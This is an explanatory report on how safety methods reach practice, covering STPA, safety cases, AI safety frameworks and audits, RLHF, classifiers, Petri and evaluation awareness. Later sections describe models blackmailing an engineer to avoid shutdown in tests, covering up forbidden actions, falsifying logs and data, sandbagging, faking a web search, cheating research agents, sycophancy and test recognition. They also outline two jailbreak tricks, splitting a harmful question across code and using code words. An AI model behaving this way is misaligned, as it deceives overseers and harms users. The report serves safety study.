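A fault tree that listed only broken parts would miss all four. The analyst then looks for possible causes of each unsafe command and writes a requirement to prevent it, for example that the car must keep braking until it has confirmed the road is clear.

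In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were on average 21% more effective than people using fault trees and 12% more effective than people using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forwards from the ways each part could fail. They also took 28 minutes longer than the fault-tree users and 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users.

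The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a more realistic trial, described in Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had appeared in service, which the experts hadn't known about. The experts had found real flaws that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked.

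Hiding the known problems makes this a much better test than applying a method to a famous accident in hindsight. But the exercises were small, and none covered a full certification project. The conclusions come largely from surveys of the participants, who may have been more enthusiastic about STPA than their colleagues. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

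STPA is much less established than fault trees. Nancy Leveson published STAMP, the theory of accidents behind it, in 2004. Thomas and Van Houdt report that companies have used STPA for 10 to 20 years, and their references include work at FedEx and on Embraer's regional jets. Yet in 2024 the FAA still had no guidance for a company that wanted to base a submission on STPA, and its staff lacked the experience to judge one.

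According to the same report, a company that tries a stronger method may find new problems with its aircraft. If it shows them to the regulator, certification may take longer, and the company will face questions that a competitor using the old method avoids. Several participants therefore saw little reason for companies to volunteer such results.

### Why investigators kept the older methods

Researchers have developed methods for analysing accidents that look at interactions across a whole organisation instead of tracing a chain of causes. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries to find out why so few practitioners used these methods. Most of the practitioners hadn't heard of the three that researchers cite most, including STAMP. Only 23% of those who listed their sources of information mentioned research literature,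 while about half mentioned colleagues and other contacts.

So lack of awareness was an obstacle here, although it explained little in the joint software projects. Better publicity wouldn't have removed the other obstacles. Of all 42 participants, 45% said that the need to hold someone accountable influenced how people analysed accidents. One expert described an analysis set up mainly to show whether a prosecution would succeed. An investigator with that job has little use for a method that spreads the causes across several departments. A manager investigating an accident in their own department also has a reason to avoid such a method.

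Participants also complained that researchers hadn't designed the methods for practitioners (43%) and wanted proof that the methods worked (38%). One health and safety professional saved a more complicated technique for major incidents and began simpler cases by asking "why?" five times. Some investigators had to enter their findings in databases built around chains of cause and effect, so they would have had to translate a systemic analysis back into the older form.

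Regulation sometimes kept practitioners from using the newer methods. A human factors expert said that nuclear regulators dictate which methods to use and are "very slow to update their opinions". Another participant said that nobody wants to change a nuclear plant once it is licensed, because licensing costs so much. A marine investigator, by contrast, could choose his own method.

Underwood and Waterson recruited whoever was available, so their percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, later consulted 29 experts and found a similar division. Researchers preferred comprehensive methods, while practitioners preferred easy-to-use methods that provided categories.

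### Research that never watches anyone work

*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) supports the practitioners who wanted proof. It argues that safety researchers rarely observe the work they hope to make safer. Many study accident reports, which other people have already filtered, or questionnaires in which workers describe their own behaviour. Thousands of master's and doctoral theses each propose a new method of hazard analysis. The inventor usually demonstrates the method on a small, specially chosen example and calls this a case study.

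Industry adopts a few of these methods before anyone has tested them, and researchers then cite the adoption as evidence of success. Rae and colleagues give STAMP as an example. They wrote that the theory had hardly changed since 2004 and that nobody had found a case where its testable predictions differed from those of its main rival. The FAA trial has since supplied some of the missing evidence for STPA, but it compared STPA with standard practice, not with STAMP's rival.

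One publication calls STAMP "widely adopted", which is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which most practitioners hadn't heard of it. The seven years between the two publications may explain some of the difference. A method can also look popular in the literature because a modest number of enthusiastic users publish a lot.

Some of the missing evidence would be very hard to get, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 20 companies each have a serious accident once every 20 years on average, and ten of them adopt a method that halves the rate. Over five years, those ten would have 1.25 accidents on average and the other ten 2.5. Chance could easily hide or reverse a difference that small. Rae and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the steps between a practice and its effect on accidents. If a practice is supposed to work by improving what workers know, researchers can check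 whether the workers know more.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the prevention of injury. Because prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, companies present evidence of the activities instead. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety staff concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and often couldn't say what a task was for.

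Such work can do harm if people trust it. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes activities that reassure people without giving them good grounds for it. A hypothetical AI example is a dangerous-capability test that every model passes because the testers never tried hard enough to bring the capability out. Managers would feel safer after each test without learning whether the model had the capability.

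Safety work may still prevent injuries, and Rae and Provan don't conclude that it is pointless. A company that did none couldn't convince anyone that it took safety seriously. But outsiders can't infer from a large file of safety documents that the risk has fallen, and the file may not even have guided the decision. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), a survey of 124 safety practitioners, found that safety decisions depended mainly on expert opinion and on what people remembered from earlier projects.

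### The safety case moves into AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice spread to offshore energy, military aircraft and other fields. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and test results or other evidence supporting each smaller claim.

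AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. Two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justified the approach partly by its record in other industries. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority and published outlines for several, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a safety case usually makes one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

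Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think the AI researchers borrowed the safety case as a document but left out most of the process behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepted the risk that remained. Most AI safety cases are instead made once the model is finished, on the grounds that tests found nothing too dangerous to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

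They also find more specific mistakes. One of the AI Security Institute's outlines links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues recommended reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although the risk case's inventors had meant it to replace the safety case and Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected it. Clymer and colleagues also defined catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves out lesser harms such as those from sycophancy, so a company could have written a good safety case under that definition and still released the sycophantic April 2025 version of ChatGPT.

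The AI researchers had anticipated part of the main objection. Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment and that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the rest of a system's life. A stronger defence is that careful development counts for less in AI than in aviation. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade has a certain thickness, but nobody chose a language model's billions of weights one by one. Developers can record every decision they made in training and still not know how the model will behave, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

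Feakins and colleagues' example of a better method has the same difficulty. To show how developers can reduce a risk, they cite the anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo, but the two companies could show its benefits only by testing the trained models. Still, under the approach that Feakins and colleagues recommend, a company would at least have to explain what it did about a hazard while it could still change the training data.

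The evidence for safety cases is also weaker than the arguments in either group of AI papers require. Rae and colleagues found almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, even though regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on them. Habli and co-authors called for research on their effectiveness in a 2016 review. AI companies might benefit from faithfully copying the practice of older industries, but the evidence for this is mostly that experienced engineers believe in it.

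### What the law asks of AI developers

Laws in the European Union and California refer to a developer's safety framework, which is its policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. The Act names one method, adversarial testing (red-teaming), but sets no score that a model must reach.

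California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The company largely decides what to promise in the framework. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of the cost of a several-hundred-million-dollar training run, so damage to the company's reputation may matter more than the fine.

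In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a low score where a company said only that it "may" do something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The right-hand column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion.

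| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing promises |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for oversight, where companies could copy other industries' practices without new research. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. They also scored close to zero for looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. Most monitor only two to four categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company could follow its framework fully and never test for sycophancy.

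The scores measure only what companies promise. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scorers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework that came third. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they scored. They took their criteria from older industries, so a low score mainly means that a framework doesn't resemble the practice there, which Rae and colleagues would say is itself largely untested.

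SB 53 may even encourage vague promises, because a company can break a promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain score, but not a statement that it "may consider" stopping. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the final version left out, though this doesn't show that fear of fines was the reason. Comparing frameworks from before and after the law took effect would provide better evidence, if the comparison included companies the law doesn't cover.

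### Four levels of audit

Publishing a framework won't achieve much if a company can write vague promises and judge for itself whether it has kept them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors use confidential information to check the claims of leading AI companies. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

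Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for all developers of frontier models, and they want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

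The levels would make it harder to present a quick check as a thorough one. The access that METR and Apollo gained later in 2026 resembles the second level in some ways, but it depends on the companies' consent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits when they buy AI and insurers could add pressure.

Audits could become a checkbox exercise. To prevent this, one proposal would create a body modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It would supervise AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company had selected, and rules would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These are sensible precautions against problems known from other industries, but nobody has yet tried the full scheme on an AI company.

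### More work, or more paperwork?

A legal duty probably makes companies spend more on safety. Hazard analysis is most common where regulators require it, and the review of 161 studies of responsible AI found practitioners using the risk of breaking the law to persuade their managers. But regulated industries are also more dangerous, so they might do more hazard analysis even without a regulator. Voluntary promises have had a modest effect on AI developers. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies that had kept a promise, linked to the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish a framework. The median score was only 18%, and at least six other companies had made the promise and not kept it.

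The evidence of box-ticking is compatible with this. A company that hires ten people to satisfy a regulator may get useful analysis from some of them and unread documents from the rest. None of these studies measured the proportions. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, asked Australian safety inspectors what evidence they relied on when they regulated management systems in the hope of making frontline work safer. Regulators who read AI frameworks should ask themselves the same question. They could also ask each company which design changes or delays resulted from its safety analysis. If a company has analysed ten models and changed nothing, an auditor could investigate whether all ten were safe or the analysis was for show.

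Good evidence from nuclear power and from the FAA's experience with STPA supports the objection that law may freeze immature methods. The danger is greater in AI because tests go out of date quickly. If a law had required a good score on a specific bias benchmark in 2024, companies might still be reporting their scores long after every new model came close to the maximum.

British regulators partly avoid this problem by using safety cases, in which the company has to show that its system is safe but can choose how. This makes more work for the regulator, who has to judge an unfamiliar argument instead of checking a list. FAA staff said they weren't yet ready to do this for STPA, and a new AI regulator might find it even harder. Under a flexible rule, a weak regulator could approve whatever companies submit.

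For AI, it therefore seems safer to write lasting duties, such as keeping records and giving auditors access, into law and to put particular tests in guidance that expires unless someone renews it. Companies would also need protection when a better test makes their model look worse. The experts in the FAA project recommended pilot programmes in which a company would openly use STPA on a real application and discuss the results with the authorities. An AI regulator could run a similar pilot for a new evaluation and agree beforehand not to penalise the company merely for finding a problem the old test would have missed.

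## Safety methods that did reach AI products

AI companies adopted some safety methods without waiting for a regulator. Four examples are training on people's preferences, training on written principles, filters for dangerous requests, and an automated test called Petri. The slowest took about five years to get from a research paper to a product, and others took a few months.

### Training on people's preferences

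In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the usual reward model predicts that someone will prefer A with probability

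1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) dates GPT-3.5, the model that brought the method into an OpenAI product, to March 2022. By then OpenAI had evidence that would matter to a product manager. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, although it also needed people to write and rank answers.

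Chalkidis, who surveyed documents on six model families from five companies, describes RLHF or a similar method as the standard way to align a model after pre-training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people do this kind of work. RLHF makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it, as Delaney and colleagues would have expected. It also rewards whatever people like, so thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025.

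### Training on written principles

Collecting people's preferences is slow, and a company that changes a rule may have to collect them again. In December 2022, Anthropic published a paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of this work. The developer writes principles and prompts a model to follow them when it revises or compares answers, then trains on the results instead of human ratings. Anthropic released the first Claude model in March 2023, and Chalkidis treats the paper as part of that model's documentation.

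People still have to choose the principles. Chalkidis found that developers seldom explain who chose them, or what the model should do when two of them conflict.

OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, is for models that reason in writing before they answer. The model learns to recall the company's safety rules and apply them in its reasoning. Another model generates the training examples, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. OpenAI had already used the method on its o-series models before publishing it in December 2024. The anti-scheming training that OpenAI tested with Apollo was a form of deliberative alignment.

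Anthropic has changed its own procedure since 2022. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training Claude first on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), then on carefully written example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations. The documents can make a large difference. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different principles.

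### Filters for dangerous requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and what to block, has a model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

The first version worked, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals, presumably mostly of users who meant no harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the extra computing and refusals limited the system's practical use. Anthropic nevertheless began using such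 filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Attackers also found ways around the early design, which checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. Some scattered a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent when checked without the question.

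Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that reads the question and the answer together. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. This difference is weak evidence that the new filter is more secure, because if the two designs were equally secure, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. But testers needed about 100 hours to find the one attack that worked on every question, while the four such attacks on the older design took an average of 27 hours each.

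The new filter needed 50% more compute than the old ones, so the team worked on reducing that. They first added a lighter filter that checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to the new filter. Later they replaced the lighter filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces while writing its answer. The final system needs a fortieth of the compute that the new filter did on its own. If the original overhead of 23.7% is still a fair starting point, the system now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 = 0.9%).

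Anthropic measured the refusals in a shadow deployment, in which the filter ran on real traffic but blocked nothing. It would have blocked 0.05% of the traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no attacker got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the official programme broke an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

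Companies also have a strong commercial reason to improve their filters, because a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) can stop them from selling a model. Anthropic released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that involved cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

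### Petri, a test that AI models run

Petri is a tool for testing how a model behaves in conversation. Anthropic released it publicly in October 2025 and added 70 scenarios in a second version in January 2026. A researcher writes a short instruction that names a behaviour, such as helping with a disguised harmful request. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user for several turns. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores the worst thing the tested model did. One recent set of tests used a scale from 1 to 10, on which a clear refusal scored 1 and practical help with the harmful request scored 8 or more.

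The main attraction is speed, because a team can test for a new behaviour by writing a paragraph instead of writing and grading many conversations by hand. The auditor also generates new situations each time, so its questions can't leak into training data the way a fixed benchmark's can. The cost is mostly the computing for two extra models.

Anthropic's researchers use Petri routinely, but it is harder to tell how often its results change a decision. Nobody will delay a release over a score of 3 until someone decides that 3 is too high, and that decision depends partly on whether Petri's scores match what happens in ordinary conversations.

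### What the successes have in common

| Method | First paper | In use | What the company gained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Answers that people preferred | People's time |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022, Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | Less need for human ratings | Computing, and writing the principles |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024, OpenAI | o-series models, 2024 | Safety training for reasoning models | Computing, and writing the rules |
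| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A safer way to sell a model with dangerous knowledge | About 24% more computing at first, roughly 1% later |
| Petri | October 2025, Anthropic | Anthropic's research and testing | Fast tests of new behaviours | Computing for two extra models |

AI companies developed all of these methods themselves, so their researchers could try ideas on the real model without a contract or a security clearance. Each method also gave the company something it wanted besides safety, or became cheap enough that nobody had much reason to object. Most of the failed methods lacked at least one of these advantages. For example, the researchers at Certus had to rebuild a working tool because it didn't fit Cisco's test system, and formal verification was too expensive for most software until AI began to write the proofs.

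These methods are less consistently linked to decisions. Filters and training change what users get, but Petri's scores could still go unread, as the dashboard of warnings at Google did.

Four cases are too few to prove that any of this caused the success, especially since they were chosen because they succeeded. If Anthropic's staff devised 50 other methods in the same years and dropped 46 of them, working inside the company would look much less helpful, but outsiders never hear about most of the methods a company drops. There are also counterexamples, such as the work on emotional reliance by OpenAI's own staff, which hadn't reached the release process by April 2025.

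### Some companies adopt much less than others

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get past the safeguards in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Getting past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same means would cost more than $14,000.

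FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that every leading model should withstand. It based the list entirely on defences that other developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short can't say that nobody knows how to do better. Passing is a modest achievement, since FAR.AI tested only some of the possible attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort.

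These results suggest that companies don't always adopt what their own researchers produce. Google DeepMind has several large safety teams, but Gemini still did far worse than the two best models. The reason was probably low priority or unfinished engineering work more than a lack of knowledge.

Some methods also don't suit some products. Arb Research's reviewers, who spent only about two hours on each entry in their review, say that Chinese companies often don't attempt even basic safeguards. Many of these companies publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filter, so constitutional classifiers would do little for such a product. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so it stays in the downloaded model unless someone trains it away.

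### Could safety research help the careless companies?

Some people who favour regulation argue that safety research makes things worse if only careful companies adopt its methods. In their view, those companies slow down and careless ones move ahead. Better models attract more investment and help to build the next models, so the lead grows until a company that skipped the safety work has the most powerful AI.

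The strength of this argument depends on how much the methods slow a company down. Suppose two companies each need six months to develop a model, and safety work adds two weeks for one of them. After seven years, the careless company has finished 14 models and the careful one 13. If safety work adds two months instead, the careful company is a whole model behind after two years. (The example leaves out the growing lead, which would make both gaps wider.)

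So far, most of the methods that companies have adopted belong in the first group or cost even less. RLHF made products better, and a filter that adds around 1% to the computing bill won't determine which developer leads. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison and were still among the leading developers. The objection applies much more strongly to long evaluations that can delay a launch. Companies have adopted few of those, which may be because they have noticed the same problem.

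Regulators also need the research. They can't require a filter nobody has invented, and they will find it easier to require one that competitors already run cheaply. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use its minimum standard when they buy AI. Government pressure can also work fast, as it did with Fable 5's jailbreak in June. So the objection is a good reason to extend the requirements to careless companies, rather than to do less research.

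### Training that improves the test score and little else

A company can use a safety method on every model and still not solve the problem. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

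Training models on cases similar to a safety test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had some of this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. Its good scores were also misleading because, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports, it had become much better at recognising tests.

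The researchers got better results with a less direct method, training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model matched the best result on the blackmail-type tests with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also did best on the broader audit. This is probably because it learned how to think about such problems instead of which answer to give in one kind of story. The experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic judged the results with its own audits.

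Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on documents about good AI behaviour improved it, and that the improvement survived later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a similar approach made little difference to one of OpenAI's own models in realistic chats and tasks. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results may both be right. A third company would still have to repeat the work on its own model before relying on either paper.

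In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, when the company had been training Claude on written principles for more than three years. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude might well have behaved worse without the training, but RLHF and written principles are about as widely adopted as safety methods can be, and they haven't made models reliably safe.

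### When AI agents devise the methods

AI may soon produce safety methods much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

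Each score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score was closed by training. They took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals, but the originals had only 2 to 7 billion weights, so even the larger models were small by commercial standards. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the study's check for lost ability was too lenient to reject a method for these drops.

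Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience of these problems, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts.

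Choosing the best of many attempts can also mean choosing a lucky one. If 150 methods that do nothing were each tested on 200 new questions that the model has a 50% chance of getting right, the best would typically score about 59%. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits make it unlikely that luck explains the main results, but a company with less careful tests could easily adopt a method that does nothing.

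In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on alignment with about 2,400 training examples, while the released version, after all of Anthropic's usual training, scored 72%. For comparison, Meta used more than 1.4 million human preferences to train Llama 2-Chat. The trial used Petri both to guide the search and to produce the final score, so the 65% may partly reflect gains specific to Petri.

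If methods become this cheap to produce, testing them will probably become the main difficulty, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. A company that can try ten methods a year on its real model benefits from 1,600 candidates only if cheap tests pick out the right ten. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Each failure therefore needs several good benchmarks, and few people are paid to maintain even one. Agents also need monitoring, since about 2.4% of the attempts involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

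The agents can't work on a failure that nobody has measured. If a thousand agents had been improving every score in OpenAI's release process in April 2025, they might have left ChatGPT's flattery unchanged, or made it worse by raising users' ratings. Agents could also help companies adopt a published method by adapting it to their own models, as Sonnet 5 did in a way. But a manager would still have to decide whether a safer model that follows instructions less well is worth releasing, and would need tests that the agents hadn't been trying to pass.

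## Predicting how a model will behave in use before it is released

A model can pass every alignment test its developer runs and still behave badly with customers. Most of these tests use invented situations or prompts chosen for their difficulty. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that instead replays real conversations using an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. The company also compared its forecasts with what happened after release, so outsiders can see where the method failed and where it worked.

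### Why test results don't carry over

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that ordinary tests are poor predictors of how a model will behave in use because their coverage is narrow, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models notice they are being tested.

Pre-release tests have narrow coverage because a company can write a test only for a fault it has thought of. OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy before April 2025, and it wasn't tracking a behavior it calls "calculator hacking" when GPT-5.1 developed it later that year. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

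Developers also tend to choose test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. These results show how a new model performs where earlier ones did badly, but not how often users will encounter a failure. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use failures of this kind fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

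### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how people grade, reward or supervise it.

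| Source of the records | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

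Most of the tests contained obvious cues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests is also skewed by a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. The rate was zero in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

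The study of metagaming that OpenAI and Apollo published in March 2026 suggests that awareness doesn't always make models behave better, which makes it harder to allow for. The researchers compared a version of o3 from late in one part of its training with the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to be honest about the log or merely to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning.

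The figures for newer models are high but don't follow a steady trend. Forkast reports that Apollo found spoken signs of awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra gives Apollo's figure as 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's figure was 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. The two figures for GPT-5.5 show how much the rate depends on the tests and settings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

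In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested.

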